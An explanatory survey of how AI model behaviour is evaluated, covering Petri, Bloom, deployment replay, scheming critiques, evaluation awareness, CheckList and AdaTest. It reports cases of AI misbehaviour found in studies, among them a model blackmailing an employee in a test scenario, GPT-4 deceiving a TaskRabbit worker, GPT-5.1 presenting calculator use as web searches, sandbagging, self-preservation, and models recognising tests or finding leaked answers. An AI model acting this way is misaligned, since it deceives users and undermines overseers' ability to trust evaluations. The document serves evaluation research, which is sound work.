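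There are fewer standard benchmarks for propensities such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for mathematics or coding. A mathematics problem has a right answer, but whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model knew and what it did earlier. Some behaviours appear only after many turns of reading files and using tools, so the evaluator has to build an environment to test them. Published scenarios may also end up in models' training data.

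Developers therefore mostly wrote their own tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies agreed to examine each other's models in early summer 2025. Each used its in-house tests, which covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse.

### From written questions to simulated conversations

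In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Many were short questions about what a model would do or prefer. The researchers found that larger models more often repeated users' opinions back to them.

Asking a model short questions about its own behaviour is easy, but the answers are poor evidence of what it will do, so an evaluator has to put the model in the situation and observe it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked nine models how often they would misbehave in various situations, then compared the answers with the models' behaviour on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. It was 0.16 when the questions were about capable AI agents in general. The models also tended to understate their own harmful behaviour.

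*Petri* (2025) describes Anthropic's tool for behaviour tests written by AI models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short text in plain language that sets out a situation, the tools the tested model should have and what to look for. A second language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the files and tool results that the tested model sees. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach. A third model, the judge, picks out the important passages and scores the conversation on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores, revises the seeds and runs them again.

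The insurance testers might write a seed in which a customer insists that an employee promised to pay a claim, although the files contain no such promise. Petri could then produce dozens of variations on this dispute.

Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor for every seed and as judge for every conversation, so each tested model produced 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had roughly the best results overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 scored worst on deceiving users. Such scores can rank models but don't show how often a model deceives people, because a model's average depends on how many seeds give it a reason to deceive. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes that mix of seeds as largely arbitrary.

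The ranking also depends on the judge. GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. Using several judges, as Anthropic did, makes one judge's bias easier to spot.

Using AI models to write tests can save a lot of time. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning. A few months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They already knew what the test should look like, though, so a new one would take longer.

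People still have to supply the ideas. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying scenarios that people had written. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, by Orallo, Romero and colleagues, describes a preprint in which leading coding models tried to automate the evaluation of agents. Their tests ran successfully only 30% of the time, though the models did better with templates and expert guidance.

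### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Petri is mainly for exploration. Anthropic researchers built a second tool to measure how often a known behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's four stages.

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any examples, and works out what the test should measure.
2. It writes scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, including the user, the setting and the instructions to the tested model.
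3. An auditor plays out each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour was present. The share of conversations that score 7 or more is the elicitation rate.

The researchers measured four behaviours in 16 models: delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions), sabotage over a long task when instructed to commit it, self-preservation, and a model's bias towards itself when choosing between options. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. Devising, refining and generating the four tests took a few days, far less time than BBQ took. However, other evaluators can reuse BBQ's exact questions, whereas Bloom normally generates new scenarios on every run.

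To check the judges, the researchers graded 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most closely with theirs, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The figure may also be slightly too high, because it is the best result among 11 judges and the researchers had refined their prompts using Claude's mistakes.

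A judge that ranks conversations well can still give a misleading rate, especially for rare behaviours. If p is the true rate, s the share of real cases the judge catches and f the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the conversations that contain a behaviour and wrongly flags 2% of those that don't. If the behaviour occurs in 30% of conversations, the measured rate is 28.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it occurs in 1%, the measured rate is 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms. The insurance testers would have to read the flagged replies before they reported how often a model invents an exclusion.

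Gupta and colleagues also checked whether Bloom could detect planted behaviours. They secretly instructed models to show one of ten odd habits, then compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine habits. The exception was self-promotion, where the conversations showed that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is strong evidence that Bloom can detect conspicuous habits, but weaker evidence that it can detect subtle ones.

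The measured level of a behaviour depends on which model plays the user. One test compared ordinary models with models instructed to become increasingly peppy. Their scores differed by about one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, but by about six points when other models did. A low score can therefore mean that the model playing the user was bad at bringing out the behaviour.

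Models' rankings seem more stable than their scores. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order for self-preference as an earlier Anthropic test had, although the rates differed. Two random rankings of four models would match only once in 24 times. Rewriting benchmark questions also changed scores much more than rankings.

Model-written tests can also start from a developer's published rules. For *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had GPT-4.1 write the prompts. They kept 20 prompts per rule and tested 16 models. When each company's own model served as judge, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce both good and bad replies, so these aren't rates for ordinary use.

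Nearly every model did badly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, but the researchers found from the judges' explanations that the low score reflected a badly written rule rather than dangerous models. The rule calls for disclaimers and generic advice. In one case, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges applied the rule as worded and marked the replies as violations.

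### MMLU questions with pushback

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by turning standard benchmark questions into a behaviour test. In one evaluation that Blandfort and Pawar used, a model answers an MMLU question, and then the user pushes back. The researchers measured, for each MMLU subject, how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

The benchmark has an answer key, so nobody has to decide whether the model was right to change its answer. It also has thousands of questions on dozens of subjects. MMLU has long been too easy to separate the best models by accuracy, but when a model answers nearly everything correctly, the evaluator has more correct answers to challenge. A model may change some answers by chance, so a careful tester would also ask some questions a second time without pushback. The insurance testers could challenge answers to their own questions by having the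 customer reply that a broker said otherwise.

Blandfort and Pawar's results also help show when testers can rely on other models' results. For the pushback test, they averaged the other models' rates for each subject and compared these with the rates of the model under study. The correlation was 0.67, so models tended to give way in the same subjects. On two tests of whether agents follow a policy, the correlations were only −0.09 and 0.38. To allow for noise, the researchers estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to a model:

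model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation possible given the noise. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be 56%. The researchers found a share of about 4% for ordinary accuracy on different subjects, but as high as 97% for the policy tests. They treat these figures as a rough guide, but an insurer that wants to know when its assistant will break the company's rules can learn very little from how other models behave.

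A generated test can apparently match the description of a behaviour and still miss the situations in which a particular model is weak. In the same study, researchers had a model write new scenarios from descriptions of the original situations, then measured how the tested models behaved in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original situations, although the correlation was 0.56 for one evaluation, of agents acting against their company's interests.

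Questions from existing benchmarks can also help explain why a model behaves as it does. The test that Anthropic rebuilt in 15 minutes used 8,000 logic questions from ProntoQA. The models got more than 90% right at every level of difficulty, so their scores revealed little. The auditor then altered a model's written reasoning so that it led to the opposite answer, and asked the model to finish. Models ignored the altered reasoning more often on easy questions, which suggests that they hadn't needed written reasoning to answer them.

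### Replaying real conversations

Real users can supply more realistic situations than a model invents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI tests a new model on past conversations. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier ChatGPT model and remove details that identify the users. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate search looks for new kinds. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see whether their forecasts of its behaviour were right.

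The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in these releases. They did the analysis when GPT-5.1 was already in use, so it shows only that the method would have caught the problem beforehand. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and rarer problems would have been harder to find.

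OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of how often known misbehaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was again on calculator hacking. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

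Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts they made by replaying conversations with those from two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The real rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in seven. The other method assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Replay was more accurate than this assumption for only 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better.

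It beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, and OpenAI emphasises this result because large changes matter most. But a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong when a rate changes a lot, and nobody knows before a release which rates will do so. The comparison with the existing tests is better evidence, although it covers only a few cases.

Replay needs many conversations to catch rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million replies, a replay of one million has only about a one in ten chance of including it. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses hand-built tests for rare but severe risks.

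Outsiders rarely have access to a developer's conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on these were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

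The insurance company's testers could replay 300 of its own old conversations with the new model, after removing customers' details. They would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any fault that affects one reply in 100. This takes much less imagination than writing scenarios, and the questions come from real customers. It works less well for an agent that changes records, because the testers would have to simulate the records too.

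### Lessons from the ape-language experiments

Another danger is that alarming conversations are easy to produce. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" (pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Later, the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in studies of scheming.

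Some famous evidence is anecdotal, such as the report that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA for it. A researcher suggested using the site and operated the web browser. The prompts aren't public, so nobody can check how much else came from the researcher.

Many studies lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to do badly, so the models may simply have been following instructions.

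A scenario can also push the model toward a particular result. In an Anthropic experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair, but the scenario put strong pressure on it and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless scenario. If a model wavers between recommending two desserts when its instructions conflict, wavering over a shutdown command may be no more sinister.

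Finally, researchers use words such as "pretending" or "knowing" without showing that these words apply. In one paper, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and the title said that models often know when they are being evaluated. But a model could sort other people's transcripts correctly without recognising when it is being tested itself.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies, including the argument that a single case is enough when the worry is about the worst a model could do. This is a fair point about ability, since one published app proved that an agent can publish an app. But the argument works only if others can see the prompts, which rules out the TaskRabbit story. A single case also can't show that a model tends to behave that way.

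Another reply is that models improve so quickly that careful controls would delay urgent findings. The critics partly accept this, but automation has since weakened the argument. Anthropic used Petri, an automated testing tool, to investigate why models sometimes report a company's wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Its researchers read conversations, picked four factors that might explain the behaviour and varied them one at a time. Models were less likely to report wrongdoing when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved, or when the model's role was to assist a user rather than act alone. Some models still raised the alarm about a company that was dumping clean water into the sea, even though the documents called it harmless. This finding, which required a control condition, supports the critics' suspicion that models partly follow the story they seem to be in.

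A third reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it schemes only when instructed to. Summerfield and colleagues answer that people can tell a compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring for an agent that reads emails from strangers. If an insurer's assistant adopts a goal it finds in a customer's letter, the company has a problem whether or not the behaviour counts as scheming. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because clearer instructions may fix a model that schemes only when instructed to, but not one that schemes without instruction.

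Petri and Bloom meet the first two criticisms fairly well, since they produce counts instead of anecdotes and make controls easy to run. They do less to prevent leading scenarios. In early versions of Petri, the auditor's messages included questions such as whether any authorities should know, so a test meant to measure independent action measured whether the model followed hints. Some of Anthropic's published seeds still include instructions for the auditor to steer a model towards bad behaviour. The resulting rates describe a model under pressure, which is useful for comparing models but not for predicting behaviour in ordinary use. Replayed conversations are better for predicting ordinary behaviour because no evaluator designed them to produce a particular result.

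Stronger tools haven't settled whether AI could lead to a loss of control. Orallo and colleagues describe a 2026 review of 19 studies on properties that could cause such a loss. The review concluded that it was only "weakly plausible" at present, because the evidence for the individual properties was poor.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness could undermine even a well-controlled test. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight or how its work would be judged.

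| Source of the conversation | Identified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (public) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (public) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
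| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

When asked, the model recognised custom tests and standard benchmarks almost equally well. Keeping a test private made hardly any difference, because the clues were mostly in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Summerfield and colleagues would point out that the first column shows only that the model can sort transcripts. The other two columns are closer to what a model does during a test, and the alignment tests stand out in both.

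A model's awareness that it is being tested probably does more harm to tests of behaviour than to tests of ability. A model that recognises an AIME problem still has to solve it, while a model that recognises a test of honesty can be honest until the test is over. Awareness can also undermine ability tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised BrowseComp and found leaked answers. The important difference is what a test measures, not who built it. A published benchmark for deception would be as easy to recognise as a custom one, and models might also have seen its scenarios in training.

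How much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is less certain. OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested was more often judged to affect a model's decisions in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. Both results are in tension with Knecht and colleagues' finding that remarks about being tested matter little.

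One advantage of custom tests is that their builders can change them. Petri's conversations contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages carried dates from before the tested model's training had ended, and the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users did. In Petri 2.0, a second model checks each of the auditor's messages and has the auditor rewrite any that seem implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds and added 70 new ones. On Claude models, the check and the rewritten seeds together reduced spoken signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. This figure doesn't include any cases where a model noticed the test without mentioning it.

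Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and connected it to Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests an agent inside the software it normally runs in, with its real instructions and tools. In the lab's *Petri Bloom*, the judge also scores how realistic each scenario is and whether the model seemed aware of the test, so evaluators can check whether the behaviour changes when awareness is low.

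However, greater realism can make a test's results harder to interpret. After the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and concluded that this was probably because they had hidden the opportunities to misbehave among so much ordinary material that some models never noticed them, rather than because the models' behaviour had improved.

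## Experiments on people who write tests

Even when a language model writes most of a behaviour test, people have to decide what to test for. In several experiments on how they do this, testers found between two and ten times as many failures when they had a list of things to check or a language model that suggested tests. These experiments all compared different ways of writing tests, so none of them shows how writing a test compares with running a standard benchmark.

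### CheckList

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduce CheckList, a method adapted from software engineering. The tester fills in a table whose rows are capabilities that most language tasks require and whose columns are three types of test. They suggest ten capabilities to start with: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, what pronouns refer to, who did what to whom, and logic.

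- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. "The food is not poor", for instance, is not a negative review.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a city, and the model fails if its answer changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. If the tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, the model should not rate the tweet as more positive.

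The last two types don't need an answer key, because the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the change. The insurance testers could raise the deductible in old customer questions and check that the payout in the reply doesn't go up.

The table shows how often Google's commercial model for sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, failed some of these tests.

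| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

These rates expose weaknesses that a benchmark average can hide. They don't show how often the model misreads real reviews, because the researchers built many of the sentences from templates and mostly reported tests with high failure rates. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, had similar scores on SST-2, a benchmark of film reviews (92.7% and 94.8%). But on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

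Ribeiro and colleagues then tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team already ran public benchmarks and had built its own for problems such as negation and emojis. When customers reported bugs, it fixed them and added examples to its tests. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, implemented about 20. It found many bugs it hadn't known about, including some in capabilities that its own benchmarks covered.

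This is good evidence that heavy testing can miss a lot. It is weaker evidence for CheckList in particular, because there was no control group. The team might also have found new bugs by spending five hours reading customers' complaints with two outside experts.

For their user study, the researchers recruited 18 people with experience in language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each person had two hours to test a version of BERT that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people, the control group, had no guidance. Another six had short descriptions of the capabilities, and the last six had those descriptions plus tools for turning one sentence into many with templates. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The figures are averages per person, and a bug is a failure that the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity.

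| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for 3.3 of the four extra bugs. The further gain from templates is too small to distinguish from chance with six people per group. People with the list wrote more tests, and a larger share of those tests exposed a bug (54% compared with 38%). Someone who had written none of the tests re-rated the bugs and got nearly identical results, so the participants probably weren't exaggerating their own discoveries.

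The list may have helped partly because Ribeiro and colleagues had already used the capabilities on it to find failures in BERT on the same task, so it pointed people to known weaknesses. The insurance testers could write a similar list covering exclusions, deadlines and deductibles, but it might help them less if nobody has yet tested an assistant on those things.

The study isolates the effect of structure on people writing tests. All three groups could look at the benchmark's questions, but none spent the two hours running existing tests and reading the wrong answers. When asked whether the session had taught them more about the model, participants who used CheckList gave an average of 4.7 out of 5, but people who had spent the time on a benchmark might have said the same.

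### AdaTest

CheckList still relies on people to imagine where a model might fail. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, which gives much of this work to a language model. Given a few existing tests, GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs them on the model under test and lists the most likely failures first. The user looks at the first few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. GPT-3 then uses these tests to generate its next suggestions.

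In one session, a user started with "This is not good", which the tested model correctly classified as negative. After several rounds, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model classified as positive with 94% confidence.

Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten experts test a commercial sentiment model and GPT-2, an early text generator. Each expert did eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList, in random order. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

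Some of these failures were in areas where the earlier, published CheckList tests had found almost none. On the same sentiment model, those tests had failure rates of only 4% for clearly positive sentences and 0% for negated positive ones. AdaTest users found that the model classified "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" neutral.

The second study involved 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for harmless political statements that a content-moderation model would label toxic. For each topic, they worked for five minutes with a simpler tool that showed the model's label as they typed, then for ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

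Because participants always used AdaTest second, some of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers estimate that it could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold improvement.

This study also shows that it matters who writes the test. Participants wrote statements for their own political side and for the other side. Other raters then judged whether they could appropriately post the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements by real members twice as often as statements by people pretending to be members. Insurance staff who invent customer questions could misrepresent customers in the same way.

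Like Petri's scores, a count of failures per minute doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, but developers can use the failures to improve the model. One team building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to find bugs and write training examples. A team member then spent about three hours finding and fixing bugs with AdaTest. On two new datasets, the model's F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms) were 65.6 and 66.0 with the team's earlier examples, and 77.3 and 76.5 with the AdaTest examples.

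AdaTest users can also save their tests and run them on another model. Ribeiro and Lundberg took a small set of tests developed on Microsoft's sentiment model and ran them on Google's. The old tests were useful as they were, but more useful as a starting point for new ones. Most topics revealed failures immediately, but the immigration topic revealed none until GPT-3 had suggested another round of tests, including "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's model labelled negative.

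### Newer studies with AI assistance

All the models in these experiments are long out of date. Today's models would rarely misread "The food is not poor", so a tester would probably need more time to find a failure. The finding that people without a list overlook whole categories of problems should last longer, since it is about people.

A more recent experiment supports the use of AI assistance. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make a shopping assistant misbehave. Each person worked both with and without AI agents that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without the agents and 14.2% with them. People also tried a wider range of attacks with the agents.

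However, the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. If an agent wrongly marks a harmless reply as a failure, the tester may not correct it, so false alarms could account for part of any rise in reported failures.

*Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) reports an experiment on ordinary software tests in which people supported by a language model wrote more than twice as many tests as people without one. They also produced more false alarms, an average of 5.1 each compared with 2.7. The paper attributes this to the larger number of tests and reports no evidence that the language model made false alarms more likely in any given test. Somebody still has to check each alarm, so an evaluator with a deadline should allow time for this.

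AdaTest has had at least two follow-ups. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) extends the approach to models that work with images. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) adds a way for users to tell the language model in plain words what kind of test to write. Six practitioners found an average of 0.83 failures per minute in half an hour. The AdaTest studies reported 0.6 to 2 per minute, but the new tasks were harder and there was no control group, so the comparison doesn't show whether the changes helped.

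Rastogi and colleagues also added a "Not sure" button, which the practitioners used when they couldn't decide on the right answer. For example, some didn't know whether a model was wrong to label "She is an illegal immigrant" as negative. They could only settle such cases by deciding more precisely what they wanted the model to do.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people making such decisions. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks for a model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several possible checks for each. Some checks are code and others are instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with these marks.

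Nine practitioners used the tool for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on the researchers' own example, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another wondered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

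People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises several evaluation tools for ignoring this and making users specify all their criteria at the start.

Criteria drift supports the idea that building a test teaches the builder something. The participants learned how the model behaved, such as that it handled hashtags inconsistently, and worked out what they wanted from it. Someone who runs a benchmark with a fixed answer key and looks only at the score never has to decide what they want. But the participants learned by reading and judging outputs, which people can also do with a benchmark's logs. METR's maintainers, for example, judged SWE-bench patches without writing any new tasks. The EvalGen study had no group that only read and judged outputs, and the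 researchers didn't test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones.

The same drift can distort a score. Suppose the insurance testers begin by failing every reply that omits the deductible. Halfway through, they decide that this matters only when the customer asks about cost. The old and new models would each pass 60% of the time under the first rule and 80% under the second. If the testers grade all the old model's replies and then all the new model's, the new one appears to be 20 points better although the two are equally good. If they shuffle the replies before grading, the comparison is fair, but both models score about 70%, which is not the pass rate under either rule.

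Regrading every reply under the final rule solves this problem, but the rule itself may be biased. Shankar and colleagues found that people changed their criteria to fit what the model did. If testers relaxed a rule after seeing a model's replies, they may score that model too generously even when they apply the rule consistently.

The testers could instead use 30 of their 100 questions to settle the criteria, then fix these and grade only the other 70. For a score near 80%, this widens the 95% margin of error from about 8 points to 9, a small loss of precision that is worth accepting for a standard that doesn't depend on the replies being scored. *Evalet* (2025) took a similar precaution by checking participants' revised criteria on a separate set of outputs.

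People may apply the same written criteria differently a month later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to correct for this. People rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, both of which included a control idea. If a person's rating of the control idea changed, the researchers subtracted that change from the person's later ratings. The insurance testers could keep a few dozen graded replies and mix them, unlabelled, with the next model's replies. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because a new model can produce outputs that nobody had considered.

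### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned evaluators to build a test or reuse one. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that the qualities people say benchmarks miss are mostly the ones they check with their own prompts. This is a reason to expect that home-made tests help, but people's opinions can't show whether these tests lead them to choose a better model.

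*EvalBuilder* (2026) compares new tests with standard benchmarks, but its test builders are AI agents. They see some models' results on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, then build new tasks meant to rank models in the same order. Part of the assessment uses models whose results the agents haven't seen. This comparison could show whether an agent can build a good substitute for a benchmark, but not whether a person would learn something that the benchmark doesn't measure.

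An experiment on people could use the insurance problem. Every evaluator would get the same two models, the same description of the job and the same two days. The experimenters would randomly assign half to write their own test and half to use any public benchmarks they liked. Within each half, some would read the models' answers and the rest would see only scores. Without this second division, the test writers might do better only because they read more of the answers.

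At the end, each evaluator would say which model is better for the job, estimate how often each one misstates a policy, list the faults to expect and suggest a fix. The experimenters would check these judgments against expert grades of the models' replies to several thousand real customer questions that no evaluator had seen, and they would try out the fixes. The number of bugs found would be a poor measure of success, because people who write adversarial tests will find more bugs even if customers never encounter them. The experimenters would also need several pairs of models, since a single pair might happen to suit one approach.

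Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the CheckList study to show which group is better at choosing a model. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other chose correctly, the experimenters would need about 80 people per group to detect the difference four times in five. At two days each, those 160 people would do 320 days of skilled work. If participants estimated the error rate instead, about 17 people per group could be enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation in the accuracy of their estimates, because an estimate carries more information than a single right-or-wrong choice.

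## How product teams test

Teams that build products on language models regularly choose between benchmarks, their own tests and informal checks, usually under a deadline. In recent studies, most of these teams started by trying the model out, made little use of public benchmarks, and relied on people to judge the output. The studies are good evidence of what teams prefer or can manage, but none measured whether teams learned more from one way of testing than another.

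### What teams report

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews between February and May 2025 with 19 people who worked on products such as a medical transcription system and a search tool for legal documents. They mostly used models that another company had trained. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks". One of the twelve, who was building a creative writing assistant, was unusually methodical. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each answer sounded like a real person, and recorded marks in a huge spreadsheet.

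Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 13 tried automated tests. Some consulted public leaderboards to choose a first model, but nobody reported running a full suite of benchmarks on a product. One engineer called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. This fits the evidence that public scores can rank a varied group of models well but are much less useful for comparing close competitors or judging how a model handles one company's documents.

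*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that companies had deployed or were piloting between April and November 2025. In 15 of 20 case studies, the team had no benchmark, meaning no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs, public or home-made. These teams relied on users' feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The other five teams had built their own benchmarks, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from material they already had, such as logs, support tickets and old test cases. So none of the 20 teams used a public benchmark as its formal test.

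Fifteen teams had no test set, partly because building one takes a lot of work. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data. One of them makes an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval, a field with almost no public data. Another team adapts its voice agent to each client's tools and way of speaking, so no single test would fit all its clients. Seven teams relied on expert review while they built test sets, so at least two of the 15 were working on one. They may have lacked the time for a formal test rather than doubted its value.

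In the accompanying survey, 74% of respondents said they relied on human checks and 52% used model judges. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if they had been a random sample, the 95% interval around 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. The 74% figure also mixes testing with supervision, because in some products an expert approves each action before anyone carries it out. If an insurance employee approves every reply, the company will catch many errors, but it won't learn the error rate unless somebody counts the corrections.

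A Microsoft study, *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), found similar habits. The researchers interviewed 26 people and received 182 survey responses about work on language models. The most common complaint, at 76.6%, was that manual testing takes a lot of effort. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this figure as the share of effort teams spend on manual testing, but the original table appears to give the share of respondents who reported the problem.

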